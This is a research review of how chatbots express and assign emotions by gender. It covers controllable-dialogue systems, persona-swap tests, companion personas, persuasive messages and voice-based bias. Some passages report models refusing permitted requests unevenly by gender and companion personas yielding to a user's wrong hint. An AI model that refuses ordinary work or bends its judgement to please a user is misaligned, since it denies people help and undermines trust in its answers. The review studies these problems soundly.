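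*DIRECTOR* (2022) added a second output layer to the language model to score every word in the vocabulary for the label, with almost no extra computation. During training, each word in a reply takes the label of the whole reply. A word like "yesterday" turns up in all kinds of replies, so its score should end up near the average. If "soldier" turns up mostly in replies labelled "male", it gets a high male score, even if something else made those replies sound male.

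Zhang and colleagues built on this in 2023 with a system called DASC (Dialogue Attribute Space Controller). DASC places words with similar associations close together in a space, and a word's score for a label depends on its position. This lets the system apply what it learns about one word to similar words, so if "nice" suits a happy reply, "glad" probably does too. DASC adds about 64 million parameters, compared with 211 million for scoring each word separately. Zhang and colleagues point out that "handsome" is close to "male" in a map of the space. A word may therefore get a high male score because of nearby words, even if it seldom appears in male replies.

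### What DASC achieved, and what the raters noticed

Zhang and colleagues tested DASC on DuLemon, a set of Chinese conversations rich in personal details, with 352,999 utterances for training and 2,412 for testing. The system controlled three things: gender (male, female or neutral), emotion (eight classes) and whether the reply was a question. Classifiers supplied the gender and emotion labels, and a reply counted as a question if it had a question mark. In the test, the chatbot received the labels of the real reply and had to write one that matched them. Two volunteers also judged replies to 100 of the conversations, chosen to balance the emotions.

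| System | Gender correct (classifier) | Gender correct (people) | Emotion correct (classifier) | Emotion correct (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 68.49% | 80% | 46.31% | 55% |
| Control tokens | 85.32% | 85% | 77.49% | 82% |
| *DIRECTOR*, extended to several labels | 95.81% | 87% | 86.73% | 87% |
| DASC | 95.85% | 88% | 86.07% | 88% |

DASC also got the question form right every time by the automatic measure and 97% of the time according to the volunteers. The volunteers rated its replies more interesting than the uncontrolled chatbot's (2.37 against 2.04 on a four-point scale) but slightly less sensible (3.28 against 3.46).

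For emotion, DASC's gain was roughly similar whether measured by the classifier (40 percentage points) or the volunteers (33). For gender, the gain was 27 points by the classifier's measure but 8 by the volunteers'. Part of this gap may be chance, because a score based on 100 replies can easily be off by six points in either direction. The two groups of conversations also differed.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason. The volunteers noticed mistakes involving gender stereotypes, such as a soldier in a male-style reply and someone who looks after babies in a female-style one, although either job should suit either gender. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many such mistakes there were. They suggest that biased gender labels caused them and propose several remedies, but tested none.

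It is hard to tell where a stereotype begins, even for DASC's developers. In their showcase example, someone feels guilty about spending too little time with family, and DASC has to reply as a frightened man. It generates "But I am afraid that my wife and children will worry about me." The developers present this reply as a success, although the wife and children are as much an assumption about the speaker as the soldier's job is.

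### Marking your own homework

The 95.85% comes from the same classifier that labelled the training data. If that classifier associates soldiers with men, a fairer version of DASC that was equally likely to use "soldier" for a woman would score lower. The score measures how closely the chatbot's replies match the classifier's gender associations, so it is useful for comparing methods of control but can't reveal mistakes in those associations.

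The classifier may also miss a gendered style it hasn't learned. Zhang and colleagues instructed ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to reply in the voice of a given gender and emotion. Its gender score was 69.49%, only one point above the chatbot with no control. Perhaps ChatGPT mostly didn't follow the instruction, or it wrote like a man or a woman in ways this classifier didn't recognise. We can't tell which, because there were no human ratings of these replies.

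*ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) retested DASC on English conversations from DailyDialog and judged the replies with classifiers that played no part in steering them. By this measure, DASC expressed the right emotion 74.65% of the time, compared with 86.07% in the original test. The language, the data and the underlying model had all changed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of circular scoring. Using separate classifiers makes the scoring less circular, but they learned from the same dataset's labels as the steering classifiers, so both could have learned any misconception about emotions that DailyDialog's annotators shared. Shin and colleagues did not test gender.

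### Gender and emotion together

The published tests of DASC can't show whether chatbots portray men as angry and women as sad, although DASC seems well suited to testing this because it takes a gender and an emotion at once.

Zhang and colleagues worried that a chatbot might match the labels by luck, by writing the most natural reply. So they took 100 conversations and asked for a reply in each of the eight emotions, whether or not it suited the conversation. DASC's emotion accuracy fell from 86% to 65%, while the control-token system's fell from 77% to 43%. The researchers kept each conversation's gender label because the context sometimes determines the speaker's gender. The 800 replies therefore show how well DASC can produce an unexpected emotion, but not whether it expresses the same emotion differently for a man and a woman.

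It could well come out differently. With several labels, weighted decoding multiplies the word's probability by a score for each one, as if gender and emotion were independent. (DASC averages the labels' positions in its space, which has a similar effect.) Suppose "crying" and "tired" are equally likely next words, with these invented scores:

| Word | Sad | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| "crying" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
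| "tired" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At α = 1, the chatbot is 2.4 times as likely to choose "crying" as "tired" for a sad woman (0.72 against 0.30), but 1.7 times as likely to choose "tired" as "crying" for a sad man (0.30 against 0.18). The man's sadness is more muted even though the sadness scores are the same for both and no rule links sadness to gender. To detect this, a tester would have to keep the conversation and the emotion fixed and change only the gender.

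### How hard to push

A fixed α applies the style label equally strongly to every word, including those where grammar leaves little choice. If α is too low, the style isn't noticeable, and if it is too high, the sentences become incoherent. Shin and colleagues instead vary the strength from word to word, based on how spread out the language model's probabilities are. The label has more influence when many words are plausible than when one is much more likely than the rest.

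The gains were modest, with DASC's emotion accuracy rising by about one point at the same level of grammar. Three human evaluators saw more of a difference when Shin and colleagues added the method to the *DIRECTOR* system, whose score for expressing the right emotion rose from 2.82 to 3.19 out of 5.

They also measured how uncertain the language model was about different kinds of word. It was least uncertain about prepositions and much more uncertain about nouns, adjectives and interjections. If someone used the method for gender, the label would therefore probably most affect the choice of words like "soldier", "sweet" and "aww". The replies might read more smoothly, but there is no reason to expect them to be less stereotyped.

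The same researchers also instructed Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, to reply with a given emotion, without using a classifier to steer it. It succeeded 76.28% of the time, compared with 75.66% for the same model under their improved weighted decoding. Emotion accuracy fell to 58.71% when the instruction also specified what the reply should do, such as ask a question or give information.

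## Tests of chatbots told to be a man or a woman

When a prompt tells a chatbot only to be a man or a woman, the model has to supply the rest of the character, so its replies are fairly direct evidence of its assumptions about men and women.

In a counterfactual swap, testers tell the model to be a man or a woman, describe an event, and ask what it would feel. They then ask again with the other gender. Over thousands of events, they can count how often the model names each emotion as a man and as a woman.

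### Angry men and sad women

Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this kind in *Angry Men, Sad Women*. They used events from ISEAR, an older survey in which about 3,000 people from 37 countries described situations that had made them feel anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. One entry is "When I had a serious argument with a dear person." They had 7,586 events after removing blank entries.

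The researchers gave each event to five models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-4. Each model got every event six times, three times as a man and three times as a woman, with the same three wordings used for both. Each time, it had to name the event's main emotion in one word. The models gave 227,580 answers, of which 212,936 were usable.

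The models answered "anger" 13,173 times when told to be a man and 7,042 times when told to be a woman. They answered "sadness" 6,886 times as a man and 10,635 times as a woman. They also answered "pride" (3,275 against 1,392) and "frustration" (9,419 against 5,990) more often as a man, and "joy" and "fear" more often as a woman.

Across all prompts, anger made up 11.6% of the models' answers for men and 6.2% for women. The ratio is nearly two to one, but the gap is only about 5 percentage points because anger was never a very common answer. The gap varies a lot between models.

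| Model | "Anger" as a man | "Anger" as a woman | Gap, as a share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 2,812 | 2,034 | 3.4 points |
| Llama 2, 13B | 2,375 | 877 | 6.6 points |
| Llama 2, 70B | 3,270 | 645 | 11.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 3,109 | 2,608 | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4 | 1,607 | 878 | 3.2 points |

The Llama 2 family accounts for 80% of the total gap in anger, but all five models gave more anger to men and more sadness to women. Other emotions were less consistent across models. For example, the smallest Llama 2 model gave more shame to women, while the mid-sized one gave more to men.

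Of the events that drew anger for a man, 53% also drew anger for a woman. The rest mainly drew sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal for a woman. The total number of anger answers for women (7,042) is also 53% of the total for men (13,173). If both figures count the same pairs of answers, nearly every event that drew anger for a woman also drew it for a man.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues think the substitution matters because anger suggests that someone feels entitled to better and may act on it, while sadness suggests helplessness.

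One objection is that the prompts encouraged stereotyped answers. One wording, borrowed from earlier work, tells the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which comes close to asking it to act out a gender. Some of the rarer answers fit this objection, since "bravado" and "stoicism" appeared only for men and "hysteria" only for women. A model might assume less about a user who merely mentions being a woman.

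### Stereotype or experience?

Men and women may react differently, and the models may have learned this. ISEAR allows a partial test of that explanation because the people who lived through the events reported what they felt.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran this check on one model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had to choose among the survey's seven emotions. They calculated recall, the share of events people had reported as anger that the model also labelled anger. Recall was 0.93 for the male persona and 0.49 for the female one.

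A model that always answered "anger" would have perfect recall for anger, so the researchers also calculated precision, the share of the model's "anger" answers that matched what people had reported. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of how often the model named an emotion to how often people reported it.

| Emotion and persona | Recall | Precision | Used, relative to reports |
|---|---|---|---|
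| Anger, man | 0.93 | 0.51 | 1.8 times |
| Anger, woman | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.6 times |
| Sadness, man | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 times |
| Sadness, woman | 0.98 | 0.46 | 2.1 times |

The model overstated men's anger, understated women's anger and doubled women's sadness, but it got men's sadness about right. If it had merely copied real differences, every value in the last column would be close to 1.

For example, when asked about an argument with a "dear person", the smallest Llama 2 answered that a woman would feel sad and a man angry, although the woman who reported the event had been angry.

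This is strong evidence against the idea that the model's answers just reflect people's experience, but it doesn't show that men and women are equally angry in daily life. The survey asked people to recall a situation for each emotion, which roughly fixed the amount of anger in the data in advance. The respondents were students, according to the documentation of a later benchmark, and their reactions may not be typical. The survey can still show whether the model identifies anger when a woman has reported it.

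This test uses two of the four yardsticks for bias, equal output and agreement with self-reports. It doesn't include the model without a persona, so we can't tell whether the male persona, the female persona, or both moved away from the model's usual answers.

### Could refusals explain the gap?

When a model refuses to answer, the data are incomplete, which matters if more answers are missing for one gender. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues discarded every answer longer than one word, which would include most refusals. This removed 14,644 answers, or 6% of the total.

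In a separate run that asked for explanations, models sometimes refused to answer for only one gender, usually women. When asked how a woman would feel if a man insulted her, the mid-sized Llama 2 model replied that it was a machine and couldn't experience emotions, but then gave hurt as the answer. When asked the same question as a man, it answered anger immediately.

The missing answers almost certainly don't affect the main result. The gap in anger would close only if 6,131 of them (42%) were "anger" from the female persona and none were "anger" from the male persona. Only about 6% of the female persona's prompts drew anger.

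### Newer models

Those five models are now old. *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) repeated the test on 12 newer models as part of a larger set of gender bias tests. It used a milder prompt ("Imagine you are a woman"), made the models choose from a list of emotions, and added a non-binary persona.

The GenderBench test scores a chatbot by the largest difference between any two of the three personas in how often they use any one emotion. In an example from the test's documentation, *Isear*, anger makes up 10% of answers for men, 8% for women and 6% for non-binary people, so the gap for anger is 0.04. GenderBench (2025) lists scores from 0.021 for GPT-4o to 0.078 for Mistral-7B and one of Google's Gemini 2.0 models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku at 0.077.

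Pikuliak names this kind of task as an area where the models do relatively well. The numbers are close to those from 2024, even though the conclusion sounds like a reversal. The same arithmetic applied to the older counts gives GPT-4 a largest gap of about 0.03, and four of the five older models would fall between 0.03 and 0.07. Only the largest Llama 2, at 0.115, lies outside the newer range. The comparison is rough because the prompts, lists of emotions and personas all differ, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is over how large a gap has to be before it counts as bad. A score of 0.07 is small as a measure of how often the persona's gender changes the overall mix of answers, but large if anger is only 10% of answers to begin with.

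Pikuliak also suspects that researchers in this field tend to publish a test only when it finds bias, which would make the models look worse than they are. That's a fair worry and a good reason to run a fixed set of tests on every model. However, this score doesn't show the direction of the bias. A model could score 0.07 because men came out angrier, because women did, or because the non-binary persona differed from both.

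AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) tested more recent models in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*. They told GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano to pretend to be people of a given age, race and gender, and to rate the person's reaction to 600 news headlines on six scales, such as calm to angry and fearless to fearful.

Female personas mostly got more negative ratings than male ones. Race had a more consistent effect, with the Black persona rated more negatively in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons between Black and White personas. So recent models still assign emotions by identity. But "negative" covers anger, fear, unhappiness and exhaustion, so we can't tell from the overall finding whether male personas are still rated as angrier.

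Models can favour an option because of its place in the list, a problem that smaller tests often neglect. AlDahoul and colleagues therefore asked every question with its options in all six possible orders, and kept a rating only if at least four of the six answers matched. This excluded close calls, which may be just the cases where a persona's gender would change the answer. They also ran the models without a persona, but under a different instruction ("Imagine you are capable of emotions"), so they warn against attributing the difference to the persona alone.

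### When the user has the gender

In ordinary use the chatbot has no gender and the user does. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, tested this by changing the addressee gender. A simulated user stated an age group, culture and gender, then described one of 300 events from ISEAR. With every combination of attributes, including leaving some out, this made 315 personas for each of four models. (A related test by Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, changes the gender of a person in an image caption.)

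Each model did two things. It named the user's emotion in one word, and separately it wrote a reply. To compare the single words, Malik and colleagues looked them up in a dictionary that rates words from 0 to 1 for eight basic emotions. "Angry", for instance, has an anger rating of 0.824. The effect of an attribute a is then the average change it causes:

τ(a) = E[Y(s, a) − Y(s, ∅)]

Here Y is the rating, s is the event, and ∅ means that the user gave no persona.

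For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, stating only that the user was a man lowered the anger rating by 0.005, and stating only that the user was a woman raised it by 0.007, which is the opposite of the stereotype. When the persona also had an age and a culture, the rating rose by 0.003 for men and fell by 0.006 for women, which fits the stereotype.

Neither result can safely support a strong conclusion. A change of 0.007 would result if two or three answers in 300 switched from a word with no anger in it to "angry". The four models were each tested with and without the other attributes, and the expected pattern of more positive emotions for women and more negative ones for men appeared in four of those eight cases. The models were also poor at the task itself, matching the emotion that people had reported only 12% to 18% of the time when free to use any word.

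### Romantic companions

Users of companion apps are the most likely to assign a chatbot a gender and then ask it about feelings. *AI Will Always Love You* (Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) tested three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3 in the role of a girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner. In some runs the user had a role too, as in "Adopt the identity of my husband, and I am your wife." The baseline was the same model with no assigned roles.

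The situations came from published lists of abusive and controlling behaviour, and the user was the one behaving badly. In one, the user got upset because dinner wasn't ready, and in another, the user put the companion down "in a humourous way".

The first of three experiments measured associations by having the model pair words such as "powerful" and "timid" with, for example, a man's name or a woman's. Larger models paired them more stereotypically, but the persona's effect was inconsistent. In the larger Llama 3, a female persona increased the bias for words about psychological abuse and reduced it for words about submissiveness.

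The second experiment asked what the companion would feel, either freely or from a list. The list treated anger and pride as stereotypically male, sympathy and happiness as female, and a few others, such as jealousy, as neutral. Grogan and colleagues then calculated a stereotype score:

stereotype score = (p − b) / b

Here p is the share of the persona's answers that fit the stereotype of its own gender, and b is the share of the baseline's answers that fit the same stereotype. If the baseline picks "male" emotions 20% of the time and the boyfriend persona picks them 30% of the time, the boyfriend scores 0.5. A score of zero means the persona made no difference, and a negative score means it made the answers less stereotyped. Because the score is relative, it can be large even when the change is small. Going from 2% to 4% would give a score of 1, or somewhat less with the small constant that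 prevents division by zero.

Personas showed no overall tendency to answer more stereotypically. In the abusive situations, female personas often scored below zero, and the gender-neutral "partner" had the highest scores. In the controlling situations, most models gave more "female" emotions when told to be a girlfriend or wife, but the scores weren't statistically significant.

This contradicts the 2024 result less than it seems to, because sadness wasn't on the list. A girlfriend persona that would have said "sadness" had to pick something else. Oddly, the score would count an answer of "happiness" to being pushed around as stereotypically female.

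Anger did follow the familiar pattern. When the larger Llama 3 chose from the list in abusive situations, male personas picked anger more often than female or neutral ones, which more often picked distress. In the free answers, the husband persona expressed the most anger, the boyfriend leaned towards hurt, and the girlfriend leaned towards hurt and fear. Because the husband and boyfriend personas differed, a test that uses only one of them to represent men could mislead.

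Which gender appeared to depart from the baseline also depended on whether the question came with a list of options, even though the model and the kind of situation were the same. With a list, the baseline model, which had no persona, chose anger about as rarely as the female personas did, so the male personas look like the ones that changed. Without a list, it chose anger about as readily as the husband, so the girlfriend looks like the one that changed.

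### Male personas gave way more

The third experiment tested whether the companion would go along with the user's opinion. The companion was asked either whether a situation was abusive or whether it was controlling, and the correct answer was always yes. The user gave no opinion in one version, suggested the right answer in another, and the wrong one in a third.

The formula that Grogan and colleagues give for the result has several terms, but accuracy on the version without an opinion cancels out, and it reduces to

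influence = (c − w) / (c₀ − w₀) − 1

where c is the persona's accuracy after a correct hint, w is its accuracy after a wrong hint, and c₀ and w₀ are the baseline's. Suppose hints move the baseline's accuracy by 10 points and the persona's by 20. The persona then scores 1, meaning that it is twice as easily swayed.

In Llama 3, male personas were much more compliant than female personas when judging controlling behaviour, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Female personas were the least influenced. Male personas complied most with a female user or one with no stated role, and much less with a male user. The differences were small for abusive behaviour.

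Grogan and colleagues suggest that an AI boyfriend or husband may therefore act more submissively and be more open to abuse, but the experiment only recorded a choice between two options. Like the stereotype score, this score can also be large when the persona reacts only modestly to hints, if the baseline hardly reacts at all. The result still shows that a persona can change a model's behaviour in a direction that no familiar stereotype predicts.

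Llama 2 showed the opposite trend, with personas less influenced than the baseline. Here refusals are a serious problem. These are the percentages of questions about abuse that went unanswered in this experiment:

| Model | No persona | Female | Male | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 15.7% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 70.3% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 11.1% | 95.2% | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.6% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 25.1% |
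| Llama 3, 8B | 0% | 4.6% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mid-sized Llama 2 model answered about 5% of the questions when given a female persona and about 13% when given a male one. A counterfactual swap is meant to compare both genders on the same events, which it can't do if the model skips different events for each. The model may have answered only the mildest cases, or only the wordings that didn't trigger its safety training. I would ignore the abuse scores for the two smaller Llama 2 models.

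This objection barely affects the surprising Llama 3 result, since those models left fewer than 1% of the questions about control unanswered. A stronger objection to that result is that Grogan and colleagues ran each prompt only about three times. They set the models to always pick the most probable next word, so repeating a prompt adds little unless something in it changes, and mostly only the order of the options did. Three shuffles are very few for a list of nine emotions, which has 362,880 possible orders, and they acknowledge that the options may not have been random enough.

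### Does one word predict a conversation?

GenderBench's emotion test asks a chatbot to name, in one word, what it would feel in a situation such as losing its wallet. Few people ask chatbots such questions, and GenderBench labels the format unrealistic. It also warns that role-play may not match how a model handles real situations.

The one-word format can exaggerate a difference. Suppose a model gives anger a probability of 51% and sadness 49% for a man, and the reverse for a woman. If it always picks the most probable word, as in the 2024 study, it will answer "anger" for the man and "sadness" for the woman every time. In a longer reply, both personas would probably mention both feelings. The smallest Llama 2 did something like this when it explained the man's anger at the argument and added that he would feel hurt and betrayed.

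Comparing one-word answers can also hide a difference between the genders. If a model gives "anger" a probability of 90% for a man and 60% for a woman, its most likely answer is "anger" for both. The same word can also come with different reasons. GPT-4 answered "surprise" for both genders when the event was discovering that one has only thought of oneself. It explained the woman's surprise by saying that society expects women to be nurturing, and the man's by referring to values that many people strive for.

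Malik and colleagues scored one-word answers and written replies for the same events. For Llama 3, adding a gender moved the emotion ratings of the one-word answers by at most 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it moved the empathy scores of the written replies by up to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 2. Those ranges include non-binary and gender-queer users, so the extremes may not come from men or women, and *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found shifts of at most 0.28 on the same empathy scale for male and female personas. A tester who looked only at the one-word answers would still have concluded that gender hardly mattered. Counting emotions would also miss differences in word choice. Replies to men used "mate" and "dude" more than other replies did, and those to women used "gosh" and "señora" more.

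A male persona that would be angry about an insult does not have to sound angry when a user describes being insulted, because its reply is meant to help the user. Sahler and Jentzsch (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, put 80 ordinary questions to GPT-3.5 without asking for any emotion. A classifier rated 55 of the answers neutral, 23 joyful, one angry and one fearful. When they did ask for an emotion, telling the model to be a man or a woman, or to be "Paul" or "Lisa", made the emotion no easier to recognise. They scored all the emotions together, so Lisa could still have been better at expressing sadness and Paul at expressing anger.

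So a one-word test probably reveals little about the tone of an assistant that answers factual questions. It should reveal more about a companion app, where a user may well ask a husband persona how it feels about last night's argument. But the app's answer would come after a long conversation, and none of these tests went beyond a couple of turns.

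## Tests of replies written for men and for women

In a test by Malik and colleagues, the empathy of the chatbot's replies shifted when a simulated user stated a gender. Other tests examine whether the arguments, suggestions and quality of the advice change too. They vary the gender of the user, or of the person the user wants to write to, but not the gender of the chatbot.

A chatbot can pick up a person's gender in several ways. Users may state it, as in "my female coworker", or reveal it by mentioning a husband. A name like Jane or John suggests it. Writing style is a weak clue, since Chen and colleagues had to pool 20 Weibo replies for each guess. Voice is a much stronger clue. In *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025) found that two standard classifiers recognised the gender of synthetic voices more than 99% of the time.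 Real voices vary more, but people who speak to a chatbot can't easily avoid giving this clue.

### Persuading a woman or a man

In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's gender. One pair asked for a message persuading "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. They used 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience.

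A judge model, GPT-4o, compared the two texts in each pair on 19 categories, such as politeness and emotional appeal. It gave each category a score from −3 to 3, where a positive score meant that the text for the woman had more of it. It judged every pair twice, in both orders, to cancel out any preference for whichever text came first. If D_j is the average score for category j, a model's total gender gap is

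G = Σ |D_j|.

The texts for women were more affectionate, polite and emotional, and focused more on the relationship. Those for men were more direct, relied more on logic and emphasized tasks and achievement more. The 13 models largely shared this pattern. For example, Llama 3.3's message to a brother suggested learning a language as a "game-changer" for their careers, while its message to a sister suggested it as a chance to spend quality time together. The gap between messages for men and women was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1, so a newer model isn't necessarily less stereotyped.

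The gap is useful for comparing models, but its size is hard to interpret. The judge had instructions to avoid scores of zero where possible, so tiny differences count. Several categories also overlap, so one warm phrase can raise the scores for "affectionate", "communal", "relational" and "liking" at once.

The evidence for the direction of the difference is stronger. A second judge model produced a similar pattern across the categories, and replacing words like "woman" with neutral ones hardly changed the scores. Human readers also found the texts for women warmer and those for men more practical overall, but they agreed so little about individual pairs that someone who receives a single message may well not notice the difference.

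The instructions probably encouraged the models to tailor their texts, because they described the model as a rhetorician who can persuade "different target groups". Pauli and colleagues also did not include requests that mentioned no gender for comparison.

The political arguments written for women and for men differed in their reasons as well as their tone. Llama 3.3's argument to women for a voting age of 16 was that it would give young women a say on education and reproductive rights. Its argument to men was that many 16-year-olds already work and pay taxes. Across its arguments, "family" appeared 62 times in those written for women and 32 times in those written for men, while "innovation" appeared twice for women and 27 times for men.

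The researchers left GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 out of this part of the study because these models refused so many of the political requests. The refusals differed by gender, with GPT-5 refusing 85% of the requests for arguments aimed at women and 69% of those aimed at men.

### Climate messages

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, tested replies to users who openly ask for targeted messages. In a typical prompt, the user requests a 50-word message encouraging men aged 25 to 44 in the Midwest to adopt clean energy. Other prompts request messages promoting fossil fuels. Each of three models wrote 440 messages, one for every combination of two genders, four age groups, five US regions and 11 themes.

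For two of the themes, Islam ran the messages through a classifier with 28 labels, 27 emotions and "neutral". These are some of the larger differences in the average probability it gave to an emotion:

| Model | Theme | Emotion | To women | To men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Future generation | Approval | 0.313 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4o | Support for climate policy | Approval | 0.371 | 0.461 |
| GPT-4o | Support for climate policy | Optimism | 0.280 | 0.189 |
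| Llama 3.3 | Future generation | Caring | 0.306 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.3 | Support for climate policy | Caring | 0.178 | 0.094 |
| Mistral Large | Future generation | Desire | 0.093 | 0.041 |

Llama 3.3's messages to women scored about twice as high for caring as its messages to men. Llama's and Mistral's messages to women also scored significantly higher for sadness, but the average scores were only 0.001 to 0.002, too low for a reader to call either version sad. None of the significant differences involved anger. The pattern of angry men and sad women from the persona tests therefore doesn't really appear in these messages, perhaps because neither emotion is very useful in an energy campaign.

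Each model wrote only 20 messages per gender for each theme. The 28 labels, two themes and three models give 168 possible comparisons. About eight of these should be significant by chance, but 25 were. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though it could explain some of the individual differences.

Islam also found that all three models sounded more certain when writing to men. The measure compares the number of words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", with the number of hedges. But it counts "can" as a hedge, so a slogan like "Together, we can power our homes" scores as fully hedged. If the models used such slogans more often for women, those messages would score as less certain merely for stressing togetherness. A separate measure, based on verbs that present people as active or passive, favoured men significantly only in GPT-4o.

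Islam concludes that adding a theme and a region to the prompt amplifies the bias. The evidence is weak because the simpler prompts produced only 16 messages per model, and Islam did not measure emotion or certainty in those messages.

### The same question from a man and a woman

Differences in tone matter less if men and women get equally good answers. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, collected 434 real questions about education, jobs, investments and health from Reddit, Quora and the finance site MarketWatch. They wrote a male and a female version of each. For example, they added only the words "for a woman" to a question about applying to medical school at 27. They gave the questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and small versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

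Their main measure of information was Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the answer's words that are x. Entropy is high when an answer uses many different words about equally often. It is a crude measure of how informative an answer is, since a list of ten unsuitable jobs can score higher than a list of three good ones.

By this measure and two related ones, the models treated men and women about equally within each topic. Only one of 48 comparisons was statistically significant, fewer than chance alone would produce on average.

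Prabhune and colleagues then asked each question 50 times per gender to look for differences on individual questions. For GPT-4 Turbo, between 1% and 9% of questions showed a significant difference, depending on the topic and the measure. That is roughly the rate expected by chance, since 5% of tests should pass the threshold even if gender has no effect. But Llama 3's answers differed in entropy on 38% of the health questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 31% of the job questions. These differences went in both directions and partly cancelled out in the averages, so the averages understate how much answers to a single question can differ by gender.

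They also had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair contained more information. It chose the man's answer more often in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and topic. But the man's answer always came first, and when Pauli and colleagues swapped the order of their messages, the same judge gave consistent scores only 75% of the time. Order could explain much of the overall tilt toward men, but probably not all of it, because men's share of wins ranged from 44% to 81% across the combinations.

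Some of the individual answers are more worrying than the averages. In one example, Llama 3 suggested jobs with higher median salaries to a man than to a woman. In another, it answered a man's health question in detail but refused to answer a woman's. In a third, the reply to a single mother implied that she was going through a hard time, while the reply to a single father did not. These are selected examples, so they show that gender can affect advice but not how often it does. Entropy would not capture the salary difference, because a low figure takes as many words as a high one.

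### When only the voice changes

A spoken test can change the speaker's gender while keeping the words the same. Choi and colleagues produced 1,151 questions in eight synthetic voices, four male and four female, and played them to six models from the LLaMA-Omni family, which had to choose between two written answers. Of the questions, 402 had nothing to do with gender, 449 offered one stereotypically male answer and one stereotypically female one, and 300 had a correct answer that depended on the speaker, as in "What are my sex chromosomes?"

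They measured how far the answers to the two sets of voices overlapped:

J = Σ min(m_k, f_k) / Σ max(m_k, f_k)

Here m_k and f_k are the numbers of male and female voices that received answer k. If all eight voices get the same answer, J is 1. If one female voice gets a different answer from the other seven, J falls to 3/5, or 0.6.

The average overlap on the stereotype questions was between 0.87 and 0.97. A value of 0.95 is equivalent to one voice getting a different answer on one question in eight, so the speaker's gender made very little difference. It also made little difference on the questions whose correct answer depended on gender, where the overlap was 0.83 to 0.94.

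The smallest model treated male and female voices almost alike, but it favored the "male" answer for both. Choi and colleagues subtracted the share of female voices that received the "female" answer from the share of male voices that received the "male" one. If a model ignores the voice and gives everyone the male answer with probability q, this score is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. The smallest model scored 0.62, so it chose the male answer about 81% of the time. A test that only compared men's answers with women's would have largely missed this preference.

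The researchers also gave the questions as text to the language models inside these systems. In the table, positive scores show a lean towards male answers, and asterisks mark statistically significant scores.

| Language model inside | Text | Speech | Speech, with "Cannot be determined" as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.02 | 0.38* | −0.32* |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | −0.29* | 0.62* | 0.21* |
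| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.41* | 0.24* | 0.24* |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | −0.22* | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.11* | 0.22* | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | −0.15* | 0.17* | 0.03 |

The models leaned in different directions when given text, but five of the six leaned male when given speech. All six use Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to convert sound into a form the language model can use, so Choi and colleagues suspect that Whisper introduces the male lean. Making the voices gender-neutral hardly changed the scores, which also suggests that the speaker's gender isn't the cause.

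This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the test didn't replace Whisper with another encoder. The language models had also had extra training to handle speech, which could have shifted their answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a weaker male lean with speech than with text, which doesn't fit the explanation. Adding "Cannot be determined" to the options left only two models with a significant male lean and gave another model a female lean.

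Other tests found that the voice did matter. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems on yes-or-no decisions about job interviews, awards and work assignments. The average gap between male and female voices in the chance of a "yes" ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 to about 20 for GLM-4-Voice. This average ignores the direction of each gap, so it can't show which gender did better, and random variation in the answers also raises it.

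A follow-up test by Wu and colleagues did find a difference in favor of young male voices. They took cases that the models had rejected and argued against the decision for up to four more turns. GLM-4-Voice reversed its decision for 91% of young male voices and 84% of young female ones. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the figures were 71% and 69%.

*VIBE* (2026) found the clearest stereotypes, using recordings of real speakers and letting the models word their own suggestions. The models suggested cooking, cosmetics and jobs such as nurse more often to women, and hiking, electronics and jobs such as mechanic more often to men. These examples come from the tasks and models with high bias scores, so typical results are weaker. Still, a model that can suggest anything has more opportunity to stereotype than one that must pick from two options.

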